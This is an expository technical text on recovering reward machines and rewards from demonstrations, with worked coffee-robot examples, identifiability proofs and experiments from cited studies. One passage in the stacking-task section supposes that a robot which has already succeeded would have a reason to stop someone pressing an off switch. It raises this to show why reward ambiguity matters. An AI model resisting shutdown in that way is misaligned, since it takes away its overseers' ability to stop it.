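| no events / asked | "asked" leads from node 1 to node 2 |
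| no events / asked, asked | "asked" leaves node 2 unchanged |
| asked / asked, delivered | "delivered" leads from node 2 to node 1 |
| asked / delivered | "delivered" leaves node 1 unchanged |

These are the transitions of the coffee machine that the designer wrote by hand.

A designer can also require that repeating a label never moves the machine again. This removes many redundant pairs and suits tasks where the time the agent spends at each stage does not matter. It would be wrong for the café that gives away every second cup, because each delivery there has to change the node.

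The learner then recovers the rewards by solving an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning problem on the augmented state, with rewards that may depend only on the node and the label. The action probabilities constrain the rewards. For example, if the assistant delivers a requested cup 7.4 times as often as they wait with it, $q$ must be about 2 higher for delivering, since $e^2$ is about 7.4. As in other inverse reinforcement learning, several sets of rewards can fit the same probabilities.

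Only this last step requires the transition probabilities and the assumption that the demonstrator acts optimally in the sense above. The search for nodes assumes only that the demonstrator's choices depend on the state and the node. A clumsy assistant therefore doesn't disrupt this search, but an assistant with irrelevant habits can. If the assistant alternates between the left and right corridors from trip to trip, their choices depend on whether the number of deliveries so far is even. The solver then needs extra nodes to keep track, although the person who wants the coffee doesn't care which corridor the assistant takes.

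### How much behaviour is enough

Two reward machines are *policy-equivalent* in an environment if their optimal policies give the same action probabilities in every state after every label sequence that can occur there. No amount of optimal behaviour recorded in that environment can distinguish them, so a learner can at best learn a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one. Outputting the same rewards for the same labels guarantees policy equivalence but is not required for it.

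Shehab and colleagues prove that a finite amount of behaviour is enough to reach this goal. Let $|S|$ be the number of states and $u_{\max}$ an upper bound on the number of nodes in the true machine. If the learner knows the exact action probabilities after all label sequences of length up to

$$|S| \times u_{\max}^2,$$

the machine it recovers is policy-equivalent to the true one.

The proof runs the true machine and the learned machine side by side. Each step has a current state, a true node and a learned node, which can combine in at most $|S| \times u_{\max}^2$ ways. A longer sequence must visit some combination twice. Cutting out the loop between the two visits gives a shorter sequence that ends in the same combination. So if the learned machine wrongly merges two long sequences, it also wrongly merges two short ones, and the solver would already have rejected it.

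The designer has to supply $u_{\max}$, because behaviour alone doesn't determine it. Someone who welcomes a thousand coffees and refuses every later one behaves just like someone who always wants coffee until the thousand-and-first is offered.

Sequences much shorter than the bound were also enough in the experiments. In the patrol task, a robot moves through four rooms on a 4 × 4 grid, sometimes slipping into a neighbouring cell, and earns a reward of 1 each time it completes the round A, B, C, D. With four nodes allowed, the bound is 16 × 4² = 256 steps. Sequences of up to six labels left only six machines, which were the true machine under each of the 3! = 6 ways to name its three non-initial nodes. Longer sequences could not narrow these down further, because the six machines differ only in the names of their nodes.

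A hallway between the rooms raised the necessary depth, even though the grid was smaller. The shortest label sequence that reaches the last node grew from ABC to A, hallway, B, hallway, C, so the distinguishing behaviour appeared later. Here are the results for all the tasks in which the learner knew the exact action probabilities:

| Task | States | Nodes allowed | Bound | Depth used | Machines that fitted |
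|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 16 | 4 | 256 | 6 | the true one, in 6 namings |
| Patrol with hallway | 9 | 4 | 144 | 9 | the true one, in all its namings |
| Stacking in order | 60 | 3 | 540 | 9 | the true one, in 2 namings |
| Stacking with a bad state | 60 | 3 | 540 | 8 | a smaller machine than the true one |
| Stacking with a bad state | 60 | 4 | 960 | 8 | over 1,000 |

### Two endings that look the same

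The stacking tasks involve three coloured blocks and three piles. In the simpler task, the robot receives a reward of 1 for building three arrangements in order, and the method recovered the true reward machine.

In the other task, the robot must build two arrangements in order and avoid a bad arrangement on the way. The true reward machine has four nodes. If the robot succeeds, it reaches a node where it earns 1 at every step forever. If it passes through the bad arrangement, it earns an immediate 0.2 and then gets stuck at another node, where it earns 0 forever. The robot behaves identically after both endings, even though the first is much better.

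The reason is that nothing the robot does at either node changes its rewards. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, every action after success has a return of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. Every action after failure has a return of 0. (The bonuses for unpredictability are the same in both cases.) The robot has nine actions, so their probabilities are

$$\frac{e^{100}}{9e^{100}} = \frac{1}{9} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{e^{0}}{9e^{0}} = \frac{1}{9}.$$

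Behaviour depends only on differences between actions, and neither node has any, so moving the blocks at random is as good as anything else.

The robot's earlier behaviour shows that it prefers success, since it heads for the second arrangement and tends to avoid the bad one. A machine with a single final node can also fit this behaviour by giving a reward of 100 for entering the node through success, 0.2 for entering it through the bad arrangement, and 0 from then on. This is why three nodes were enough.

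With four nodes allowed, the solver can keep two final nodes, but the robot's behaviour doesn't determine how labels should move the machine between them. The solver can also use the spare node elsewhere. Shehab and colleagues take the more than 1,000 solutions as a sign that recovering a unique machine of the true size needs longer sequences. Longer sequences may rule out some of these solutions, but they cannot identify the true machine, because the robot acts at random after both endings, no matter how long the sequence is.

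The smaller machine leads to the same behaviour as the true one in the original environment, but the difference could matter elsewhere. Suppose the robot later works in a room with an off switch that stops all further rewards. Under the true machine, a robot that has already succeeded would lose a return of 100 if somebody pressed the switch, so it has a reason to prevent that. It would lose nothing under the smaller machine. Even in the original room, a designer could not rely on the smaller machine's current node to check whether the robot had succeeded.

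### When the probabilities are estimates

The theorem assumes exact action probabilities, but a real observer has to estimate them from a limited number of runs. If the assistant goes to the kitchen on seven of ten trips after one history and on six of ten after another, the estimates differ, although the true probabilities may be equal. Treating every such difference as real would give the solver many false conditions.

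In the journal version of their study, Shehab and colleagues extend the method to finite sets of demonstrations. They accept two histories as different only if the gap is too large to be a likely accident. Suppose the learner has seen the same state $n_1$ times after one history and $n_2$ times after the other. It accepts the pair if

$$(2^{|A|} - 2)\left(e^{-n_1\epsilon^2/2} + e^{-n_2\epsilon^2/2}\right) \le \alpha,$$

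where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $\alpha$ is the tolerated risk, and $\epsilon$ is half the sum of the differences between the estimated action probabilities.

Suppose the assistant in the hall either goes to the kitchen or waits, and the estimates for going to the kitchen are 80% and 20%. Then $\epsilon$ is 0.6. With six actions and $\alpha = 0.001$, the robot needs 66 observations after each history. If the estimates are 55% and 45%, it needs 2,346. The robot therefore needs many demonstrations to detect weak preferences or preferences that show up only after rare histories.

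Some false pairs remain. With the original method, one false pair can force an unnecessary node or leave no solution. Shehab and colleagues therefore switch to *weighted MAX-SAT*, in which the solver must still produce a well-formed machine but satisfies as many of the distinguishing pairs as it can, rather than all of them.

Shehab and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to touch a blue, a yellow and a red target in that order. The learner collected 1,472 distinguishing pairs from a million runs at $\alpha = 0.001$, and 1.9% of the pairs were false. The ordinary solver found no machine. The new version found two machines, not counting renamings, and it found the same two when they removed the false pairs using the true machine. The correction for errors therefore worked, but a million runs did not narrow the result to one machine.

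Making the test a hundred times stricter reduced the share of false pairs only to 1.36%. The drop would probably have been larger if sampling error were the main cause. Some of the false pairs may instead come from the demonstrator, a trained neural network that may not behave exactly as the theory assumes.

The last test used data from ten thirsty mice that had explored a dark maze with 127 locations, one of which had water. The data consisted of 200 trajectories, each 22 steps long. Given labels for water, home and everywhere else, and a limit of two nodes, the method found a single reward machine. It fits other researchers' earlier description of the mice, which first look for water and, after drinking, explore or go home.

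This is an encouraging demonstration on noisy data but weaker evidence about mice, because nobody knows the true machine. A two-node machine also could not show thirst fading over several drinks, because it can only distinguish "before" from "after". Even if the mice behaved in completely opposite ways after two histories, the statistical test would need 21 visits to the same location after each one, which is a lot for a dataset of 4,400 recorded steps.

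### Learning the event labels as well

So far, somebody has had to tell the learner which events to look for. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes this requirement. The learner knows the demonstrator's action probabilities after each sequence of states. A solver then looks for a reward machine together with a labelling function, which assigns every state to one of a few groups that act as labels.

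The same length bound applies, but the number of sequences is now a serious problem. For the patrol task without labels, sequences of up to nine states produced about 414 million distinguishing pairs, taking up 24.8 gigabytes. From only a random sample of these pairs, the solver still recovered both the rooms and the machine. It found 36 solutions, all renamings of the true one (six ways to name the nodes times six ways to name the labels).

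To avoid collecting so many pairs, Shehab and colleagues let the learner choose which histories to test. It starts with short sequences and a set of machines that fit them. It then looks for two longer histories that lead to the same node in about half of these machines and to different nodes in the rest. If the demonstrator behaves differently after the two histories, the machines in which they lead to the same node must be wrong. If the demonstrator behaves the same way after both, the learner can't eliminate any machines, because the demonstrator can behave the same way at different nodes.

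In the patrol task, sequences of up to six states left 1,152 candidates, of which 36 were correct. In principle, five questions that each halved the candidates could leave only the correct ones. The learner asked about 250 pairs at each further length, using a sample of the candidates to choose them. With a sample of 200 candidates, 96.6% of 30 trials reached the true machine, up to renaming, by length 13, compared with 83.3% with a sample of 100. Choosing pairs at random left 378 candidates on average.

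At length 13, the learner had stored about 0.29 million distinguishing pairs, compared with 414 million from the exhaustive search at length 9. Running time fell less, from about two hours to one, and most of that hour was spent solving the initial problem.

The method also worked in a warehouse task, where a robot had to move between a pickup point and a drop-off point without entering a danger zone. When the learner sampled 100 candidates, all 15 trials reached the correct solutions by length 12. Choosing pairs at random had made no useful progress by length 20.

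In these experiments, the learner could look up the demonstrator's exact action probabilities after any history it chose. With a human demonstrator, those probabilities would have to be estimated from many choices in each situation. For seven rounds of 250 pairs of histories, 60 observations after each history would total 210,000 choices. Shehab and colleagues call the work a foundational step and list learning from finite data among the open problems.

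They also note that the learner stops only when all remaining machines are renamings of one another, which may be stricter than necessary. In the stacking task with two indistinguishable endings, a learner that allowed four nodes could keep making queries forever. They propose stopping once all remaining machines are policy-equivalent.

Learning the labels doesn't help with events that leave no trace in the recorded states. Suppose the assistant overhears requests in the corridor that the robot misses, so that a request is outstanding on 30% of the occasions when the robot has recorded none. If the assistant goes to the kitchen 80% of the time when there is a request and 20% of the time when there isn't, the robot sees them go on 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% of the occasions with no recorded request. It will infer that they have a weak interest in coffee.

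Shehab and colleagues intend their method to find the memory that the task itself requires. But an assistant who counts cups because the coffee machine locks after ten will also behave differently depending on the count, and the learner may attribute that difference to the goal.

### Inferring a formula instead

A learner can also summarise demonstrations as a temporal-logic formula. A formula only separates acceptable runs from unacceptable ones, so the learner doesn't have to find a reward for every event. Shehab and colleagues (2025) mention methods by Neider and Gavran (2018) and by Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2020) that infer formulas from satisfying runs, violating runs or both. They note that these methods may need a large labelled data set.

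*Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) notes that demonstrations usually contain only good runs. It cites methods by Shah and colleagues (2018) and Roy and colleagues (2023) that learn from good runs alone, usually by assuming access to the event labels that are true at every step. More recent methods also learn how states map to labels, though this remains difficult when the states are continuous.

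Too many formulas fit a set of good runs. A formula that is always true fits any set of demonstrations, and so does one that allows only the runs in that set. Researchers therefore often limit the search to certain templates or classes of formulas. A template such as "every X is eventually followed by Y" can express that each request gets a coffee, but it cannot express a goal whose form the designer did not anticipate.

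The learner can also ask how surprising the demonstrations would be if the assistant cared about less. Suppose it is considering two rules:

- Every request gets a coffee.
- Every request gets a coffee, and nobody gets a coffee without a request.

Suppose a quarter of the possible runs that obey the first rule also obey the second. If the assistant cared only about the first rule and chose evenly among the runs that obey it, the probability that ten runs would all obey the second is $(1/4)^{10}$, about one in a million. The second rule is then a much better explanation of ten runs that all obey it.

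The same argument also supports accidental patterns. If the assistant always takes the left corridor because it is shorter, "always take the left corridor" looks like part of the goal. The learner can avoid this mistake only if it considers what the environment makes easy. The reward machine method does so in its last step, where it searches for rewards that explain the assistant's choices given the layout of the office. It can also represent how much worse one mistake is than another, whereas in a formula both an ignored request and an unwanted coffee are simply violations.

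But formulas are easier to check with a person. To find out whether it must use the left corridor, the robot can deliver a requested coffee through the right one and ask whether that was acceptable. If the person says yes, the robot can rule out every candidate formula that requires the left corridor.

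## How memory makes a reward harder to identify

Even if the coffee robot watched the assistant long enough to learn the exact probability of each action in every situation, it could not identify a single reward, because many different rewards would produce the same behaviour. Markov rewards already have this problem, and every added node makes it worse.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Part of the ambiguity is only a matter of units. If an agent always takes the best action, doubling every reward doesn't change its behaviour. Adding 1 to the reward for every step doesn't either, if all runs are the same length. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this *representational unidentifiability* and compare it to choosing between dollars and cents. They also include the reward that is zero everywhere, which fits any demonstration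 because it makes all behaviour equally good.

Potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each reward, produces candidates that differ in more than their units. With discounting, the additions along a trajectory are $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$, then $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and so on. Over unlimited time, everything cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every policy that starts in $s_0` therefore gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. This is why the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell holds in every environment. Each choice of $\Phi$ therefore gives an observer another candidate for the original reward.

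Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the candidates for a demonstrator like the one in the previous section, who maximises the return plus a bonus for unpredictability. If $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus and $V(s)$ the best achievable value from state $s$, the action probabilities are

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{(q(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda}, \qquad q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

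Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

The observer knows $\pi$ but not $V$. Cao and colleagues prove that any choice of $V$ works. If the observer picks arbitrary numbers for $V$ and calculates $r$ from this formula, then $q(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a \mid s) + V(s)$. Because the probabilities in each state add up to 1,

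$$\lambda \log \sum_a e^{q(s,a)/\lambda} = V(s).$$

The best achievable value has to satisfy this equation, which has only one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1. The chosen numbers are therefore the true values under the calculated reward, and $\pi$ is the best policy for it. The assistant's choice of an action shows that they expect it to turn out well, but not whether the reward comes immediately or later.

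### Counting the free numbers

The coffee robot has 12 states and six actions, so a reward $r(s,a)$ has 72 entries. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the assistant's behaviour supplies only 12 × 5 = 60 independent numbers. The remaining 12 are the free values of $V$, one per state.

The coffee machine's two nodes give 24 augmented states, each with one free number. Only 18 of these states can occur, so only 18 of the numbers matter. Each extra node adds at most one free number per state. If the robot used its last five states as memory, there could be up to 248,832 free numbers.

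Some of the new candidates describe quite different people. Suppose $\Phi$ is 1 at $u_1$, where a request is outstanding, and 0 at $u_0$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, shaping changes the rewards as follows, leaving out the case of a request and a delivery at the same moment:

| Node | Event | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | none | 0 | 0 |
| $u_0$ | asked | 0 | 0.9 |
| $u_0$ | delivered | −1 | −1 |
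| $u_1$ | none | 0 | −0.1 |
| $u_1$ | asked | 0 | −0.1 |
| $u_1$ | delivered | +1 | 0 |

The original reward describes a person who values getting the coffee they asked for. The shaped reward describes a person who enjoys asking, dislikes waiting and gets nothing from the coffee except an end to the wait. An assistant would behave the same under both. On the original 12 states, $\Phi$ could not depend on whether a request is outstanding, so the shaped reward is a candidate only because of the memory.

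Both rewards in the table depend only on the node and the event label. If the observer considers only rewards of this kind, two nodes and three labels leave six reward values to fit, instead of 144 for all combinations of state, node and action. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) studies the more general case of rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and shows that a reward is easier to identify when there are fewer features. Here the features would be the probabilities of the six pairs of node and label.

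Behaviour still leaves at least two of the six numbers free, because $\Phi$ can take any value at each node without breaking the restriction. If the two values are equal, they add the same constant to every step; otherwise, they give candidates like the one in the table.

The restriction is also an assumption about the person. If they dislike the robot lingering in the office, none of the six values can represent that. The learner may then attribute the assistant's quick exits to something else, or fail to explain them.

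### A reward for whatever the person did

Suppose the reward may depend on the entire history $h$. If the person always takes the same action after the same history, define

$$r(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \text{ is what the person does after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The person's behaviour then earns the highest possible return, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. For example, this reward would imply that an assistant who forgets every fourth request and spills every seventh cup wanted to do both. The same construction works for any other behaviour, so observing behaviour cannot rule out that the person wanted to do whatever they did.

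Rewards on the agent's state allow a similar trick. Cao and colleagues note that if a learner infers a single best action in each state, giving that action any positive reward and every other action 0 will fit. But on the 12 coffee states, the trick can reproduce only behaviour that depends on the current state. If an assistant in one recorded state usually leaves for the kitchen after a request but usually stays put without one, that behaviour contradicts the state-based model. A model whose reward depends on the whole history can fit any behaviour, so a perfect fit is no evidence for it.

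Making the demonstrator noisy does not help identify the reward. Setting $V = 0$ gives the reward $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid h)$. If the assistant remembers a request 90% of the time, remembering earns about $-0.11\lambda$ and forgetting about $-2.30\lambda$. These values reflect only how often the assistant did each, so they would be the same whether it forgot by accident or skipped one request in ten on purpose.

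### What a preference for small machines assumes

The usual response is to limit the number of nodes or to choose the smallest machine that fits. This makes the explanation falsifiable again, since a two-node machine cannot explain every pattern of behaviour. It also greatly reduces the number of machines to search. With three labels, there are $N^{3N}$ ways to connect $N$ nodes: 64 for two nodes, 19,683 for three and about 16.8 million for four, counting machines that differ only in the names of their nodes as separate.

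But the limit works only if people's goals need less memory than their habits and mistakes do. This is plausible for a delivery procedure designed with a few stages, but less so for a person's tastes, which can have many exceptions. Somebody may usually want coffee when they ask for it, but want it unasked after a bad night and have to avoid it in the days before a medical test. Each exception may need extra nodes, and a rare one may not appear in the data at all. If it doesn't, a learner that favors small machines will leave it out, even if it matters most.

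The preference also affects how the learner fills gaps in the data. Suppose a person welcomes only three coffees a day, but the assistant has never had more than two requests in a day. The learner will assume that the person always wants another. Even complete data may not help. In the block-stacking task, the smallest machine that fitted the robot's behaviour merged success and failure into one node.

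The labels also affect what counts as small. If there is a label for "fourth or later cup today", the learner doesn't have to count cups. The designer's choice of labels therefore partly determines which goals the learner treats as simple.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't let a learner separate goals from mistakes either, if it has to infer both. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports a 2018 analysis by Armstrong and Mindermann of learners that infer a reward and a model of the person's decision-making from the same behaviour. A learner that prefers the simplest combination of the two always has degenerate solutions, and one is that the person is perfectly rational and wants whatever they do. To exclude that solution, a designer needs information from outside the behaviour, such as the assistant saying they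 didn't mean to spill the coffee.

### Splitting a total among the steps

Scores for whole runs create a different ambiguity, because they don't determine how the reward is divided among the steps. If a two-step run scores 1, the step rewards could be (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5).

For a Markov reward, the totals from other runs help narrow down the reward at each step. Suppose the agent chooses between two options at each of two steps, and the reward may also depend on the step number. The four possible runs give four totals from which to find four rewards. One number remains undetermined, because adding a constant to both first-step rewards and subtracting it from both second-step rewards leaves every total unchanged.

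If the second reward may depend on the first choice, the learner has six rewards to find, two for the first step and four for the second. The same four totals determine them only up to two free numbers. The learner can attribute the reward to the first step in runs that begin with one option and to the second step in runs that begin with the other, and further runs cannot rule this out.

Comparing two trajectories reveals only the difference between their total rewards, so comparisons determine the reward slightly less precisely than scores do. *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) considers a reward that may change from step to step but doesn't otherwise depend on history. Even if the learner knows the exact probability of every preference, it can identify this reward only up to a separate additive constant for each step.

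These choices don't affect an agent that maximises the undiscounted total over runs of fixed length, but they can affect one that discounts. Suppose one run has a total of 1 and another has a total of 0.95, with the 0.95 all earned at the first step. If the learner splits the first total as (0, 1), an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ values that run at only 0.9 and chooses the other, against the person's preference. The recurrent model that reads totals from its memory avoids an arbitrary split by crediting each step with the change in the predicted total. This convention is sensible, but other splits would fit the person's scores equally well.

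### A missing feature that looks like memory

Sometimes a learner infers that a goal depends on the past when it depends only on the present. Suppose a person wants coffee exactly when they have a visitor. The robot cannot see visitors, but it hears the doorbell when they arrive. In the recorded runs, coffee always arrives soon after the bell, while the visitor is still there. A learner that compares histories will find that the bell matters and add a node for "the bell has rung".

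This node predicts the assistant's behaviour well as long as visitors stay for coffee. If a visitor leaves early by the back door, the node does not change, and the robot brings coffee to somebody who no longer wants it. If the robot had a sensor that detected visitors, it would need no memory.

The robot's current state may not show whether the person wants coffee because the bell rang earlier or because a visitor is present now. Adding the sensor to the state helps to distinguish these explanations, provided that the data include times when the bell had rung but the visitor had left. If the assistant's choices then depend only on the sensor, the learner can drop the node. Without the sensor, the learner could compare days on which visitors stayed for different lengths of time, but it would have to know to look at visits.

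### When the ambiguity matters

A designer doesn't need to remove ambiguity that has no effect on how the robot will use the reward. Skalse and Abate formalize this by treating ambiguity as harmless if any two rewards that the data cannot separate lead to the same result in the intended use.

Cao and colleagues prove that this condition holds for the noisy demonstrator they describe if the robot uses the learned reward in the environment where it learned it. All the candidate rewards then rank all policies in the same order. If the demonstrator instead always takes the best action, the candidates share the same best policies but may rank the rest differently. This disagreement matters if the robot is too slow or clumsy to carry out the best policy and has to choose between second-best ones.

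The guarantee no longer holds in a new environment. Suppose the coffee machine makes hot and lukewarm cups equally often, and the person values either at 1. A reward of 101 for hot coffee and −99 for lukewarm coffee has the same average, so it explains the same behaviour. If a new machine makes a hot cup 49% of the time, the true average is still 1, but the other reward now averages 0.49 × 101 − 0.51 × 99 = −1, and the robot stops delivering.

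Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the transition probabilities, however small, makes such failures possible. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where a larger distance allows a larger loss from using one reward in place of the other. After the change, every group of candidates that the data cannot separate contains pairs at the maximum distance, or as close to it as one likes. This is a worst-case result, and few designers would pick a reward of 101 for a hot cup, but much less contrived candidates can also fail.

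Suppose the office installs a screen on which the robot can cancel a request. Cancelling moves the machine from $u_1$ to $u_0$ without a delivery, which never happened while the robot was learning, so the designer gives it a reward of 0. From the kitchen without coffee, the robot can either deliver on its fourth action or cancel at once:

| Reward | Deliver | Cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $0.9^3$ = 0.729 | 0 |
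| Shaped | −0.1 − 0.09 − 0.081 = −0.271 | 0 |

The robot brings the coffee under the original reward but cancels every request under the shaped one, because only ending the wait mattered. Shaping would have kept the best policy the same only if cancelling had earned −1, but nothing in the data indicated this.

Changing the discount factor can also cause trouble. Suppose the kitchen robot could instead do another job that is worth 1 immediately but leaves the request unanswered for good. At $\gamma = 0.9$, answering the request is worth 0.729 more than leaving it unanswered under both rewards, so the robot takes the other job. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the difference is $0.95^3$, or about 0.86, under the original reward but about 1.71 under the shaped one, because the robot would otherwise keep losing 0.1 at every step. The robot therefore takes the other job under the original reward but fetches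 coffee under the shaped one. Skalse and Abate prove that no standard model of the demonstrator guarantees a good reward for a different discount factor, unless the agent's actions don't affect what happens next.

### More environments and more demonstrators

The disagreement at $\gamma = 0.95$ can also help the learner, because a second assistant with that discount factor would reveal which of the two rewards is right. Cao and colleagues prove that two demonstrators who share a reward are enough to identify it up to a constant, if their discount factors or environments differ in a suitable way. The calculation also shows when no common reward explains both demonstrators.

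Rolland and colleagues' condition is hard to check, so they turn it into a calculation. Each of the two demonstrators has one unknown value per state, so the 18 augmented coffee states give 36 unknowns. The reward must be the same for both demonstrators for every state and action, which gives 6 × 18 = 108 linear equations. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when these equations have rank 35, which leaves only one number undetermined. When the demonstrators differ only in their discount factors, one need only check whether the actions differ enough in where they lead.

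However, the coffee robot fails this test if people ask for coffee regardless of what the robot does. An assistant with no influence over requests would then behave the same way whether being asked was worth 5 or −5 to the person. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators can remove this kind of ambiguity, even if people ask more often in some offices than in others. The ambiguity is harmless until a robot can influence requests, for example by asking everyone it meets whether they would like a coffee.

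The test also requires accurate values for the transition probabilities and discount factors. Nobody can directly observe a person's discount factor, and Skalse and Abate find that even a mild error in it can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. If the second assistant's discount factor were 0.91 instead of 0.95, the values of answering the request under the two rewards would differ by only about 0.08, compared with 0.86, so errors in the estimates could easily hide the difference.

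Amin and Singh let the learner choose the environments in which it observes the demonstrator. They assume that the demonstrator always takes the best action and that the reward depends only on the state. If the learner can choose any transition probabilities, the number of environments it needs to find the reward up to its units is small and grows logarithmically. If it must choose from a fixed list, picking the most informative remaining environment each time comes close to the best possible choice.

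Memory limits this power because an experimenter can move the kitchen or lock a door, but cannot change how events determine the node. In every building, a request stays outstanding until coffee arrives. The experimenter has to stage a request to observe the assistant at $u_1$, and a whole series of events to observe the assistant after a rare series. All the demonstrators must also have the same nodes. If one assistant remembers which requests were urgent and another does not, the learner cannot simply combine their behaviour.

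A designer may not need to identify the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which any reward that fits two demonstrators leads to the best policy in a particular third environment, even though the reward remains ambiguous.

### Choosing which runs to compare

A designer who can question the person has more control than one who can only observe. Drago and colleagues calculate in their 2026 study how many comparisons a learner needs to find a reward that reproduces all of a person's preferences between runs. For $H$ steps, $S$ states and $A$ actions, their lower bounds are as follows. The last column applies them to six-step runs of the coffee robot, with 18 augmented states in the first three rows and the original 12 states in the last:

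| What the learner assumes and receives | Comparisons needed | Coffee robot |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward; exact probability of each preference | $H(SA - 1)$ | 642 |
| Markov reward; consistent choices, all questions fixed in advance | $HSA(SA - 1)/2$ | 34,668 |
| Markov reward; consistent choices, each question based on earlier answers | of order $HSA\log_2(SA)$ | about 4,400 |
| Any utility of the whole run | every run at least once, $(SA)^H$ runs | about 70 billion |

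The last row shows that the whole-history problem also applies to comparisons. If each run can have its own utility, comparing some runs gives no information about a run the person has not seen. (The count includes sequences that cannot happen in the office, but even a small fraction of that number would be too many.) Drago and colleagues therefore restrict themselves to Markov rewards. They add that a learner can use a Markov approximation when the true utility depends on history, with slightly worse performance, and cite their 2025 bound on the loss. For the coffee robot without its extra bit, however, that bound allows the largest possible loss.

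The figures for the augmented states are optimistic because the method compares runs that differ in a single state and action at one step. Removing the request from a run changes the node at every later step until the next request or delivery. No run can have a request outstanding without a request in its history, so the person cannot judge one. The designer would have to find the rewards from runs that differ in several places at once. Drago and colleagues already list the assumption that the learner can construct any run as a limitation.

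Real answers also vary, so the learner uses the usual choice formula to estimate the difference between two totals from how often the person prefers one run. These estimates are most precise when the person is nearly indifferent, so the learner should ask about pairs that are as similar as possible and repeat each question many times. Drago and colleagues find this counterintuitive and suspect a limitation of the formula. A person who has to compare hundreds of almost identical coffee runs may well start choosing at random, and a learner using the formula would take this as a sign that the runs are equally good. The way people compare runs also matters. Knox and colleagues prove that choices based on regret can identify a reward whose best policies are correct in cases where choices based on summed rewards cannot.

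### Acting when several rewards remain

The robot still has to act when nobody can collect more data. Most methods pick one of the reward functions that fit the data, more or less arbitrarily, and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across those reward functions.

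For the robot with the cancellation screen, suppose that only the two rewards in the table remain. Delivering loses nothing under the original reward and 0.271 under the shaped one. Cancelling loses 0.729 under the original reward and nothing under the shaped one. Delivering is therefore the safer choice. (A robot that delivers 73% of the time at random would reduce the largest expected loss to about 0.2, though the person waiting for coffee may not appreciate it.)

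The largest possible loss also indicates whether the designer should look for more data before letting the robot act, but it depends heavily on which candidates the designer allows. If $\Phi$ at $u_1$ is 100 instead of 1, every step of waiting lowers the reward by 10, and delivering instead of cancelling loses more than 99. That candidate explains the assistant's behaviour as well as the other two, and would make the robot cancel. Lazzati and Metelli avoid unlimited losses by requiring every reward to lie between 0 and 1. To set such limits, a designer has to know roughly how much a minute of waiting could matter to the person compared with a cup of coffee, which the assistant's behaviour does not show.

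## Checking the recovered reward and its event detectors

A correct reward machine can still give the coffee robot the wrong rewards, because it depends on what the event detectors report. If the microphone misses a request, the machine stays at $u_0$ and gives −1 for a delivery that should get +1. If the microphone reports a request that nobody made, the machine moves to $u_1$ and gives +1 for an unwanted cup.

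How long such an error lasts depends on the machine. In the coffee machine, "asked" leads to $u_1$ and "delivered" leads to $u_0$ from either node, so the next event the robot detects correctly returns the machine to the right node. After a missed request, however, the robot has no reason to deliver, so the person has to ask again. In the café that gives away every second cup, each delivery switches the node, so after one missed delivery the café charges for the wrong cups until a second mistake cancels the first.

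### How detection errors add up

Suppose a task needs five detections in order, and each succeeds with probability 0.9. If the errors are independent, all five succeed with probability $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. If the errors have a common cause, such as a loud fan that runs on one day in ten, the robot makes all five detections on 90% of days and none on the others.

False alarms are a bigger problem for rare events. In an example from *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, a robot moves on a grid of 108 cells, two of which contain a coffee machine. Its coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both at a coffee machine and elsewhere. When the sensor fires, the probability that the robot really is at a coffee machine is

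$$\frac{0.99 \times 2}{0.99 \times 2 + 0.01 \times 106} \approx 0.65,$$

so about one alarm in three is false. To raise this probability to 90%, the sensor would have to be right about 99.8% of the time.

### Keeping a probability for each node

Instead of committing to one node, the robot can keep a probability $b_t(u)$ for every node and update it after each step:

$$b_{t+1}(u') = \sum_{u} b_t(u) \sum_{\sigma:\ \delta_u(u,\sigma) = u'} P(\sigma),$$

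where $P(\sigma)$ is the detector's probability for the set of events $\sigma$. If the robot is at $u_1$ with probability $q$, delivering is worth $2q - 1$, as it was for the request in the corridor.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* that this update can be badly wrong because it treats every reading as new evidence. Suppose the coffee robot hears a murmur that has a 30% chance of being a request, so delivering is worth −0.4. If the same murmur continues for a second step, the update raises $q$ to $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$, and the robot sets off with a cup, although it has learned nothing new. The 99% sensor has the same problem. If the robot stays in one cell while the sensor keeps firing, it becomes 88% and then 96% sure that it has found coffee.

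Li and colleagues compared three ways of tracking the node:

- The *naive* method accepts the detector's best guess and keeps a single node.
- *Independent belief updating* uses the formula above.
- *Temporal dependency modelling* trains a network to predict the probability of each node from the whole history, so it can learn that repeated readings are related.

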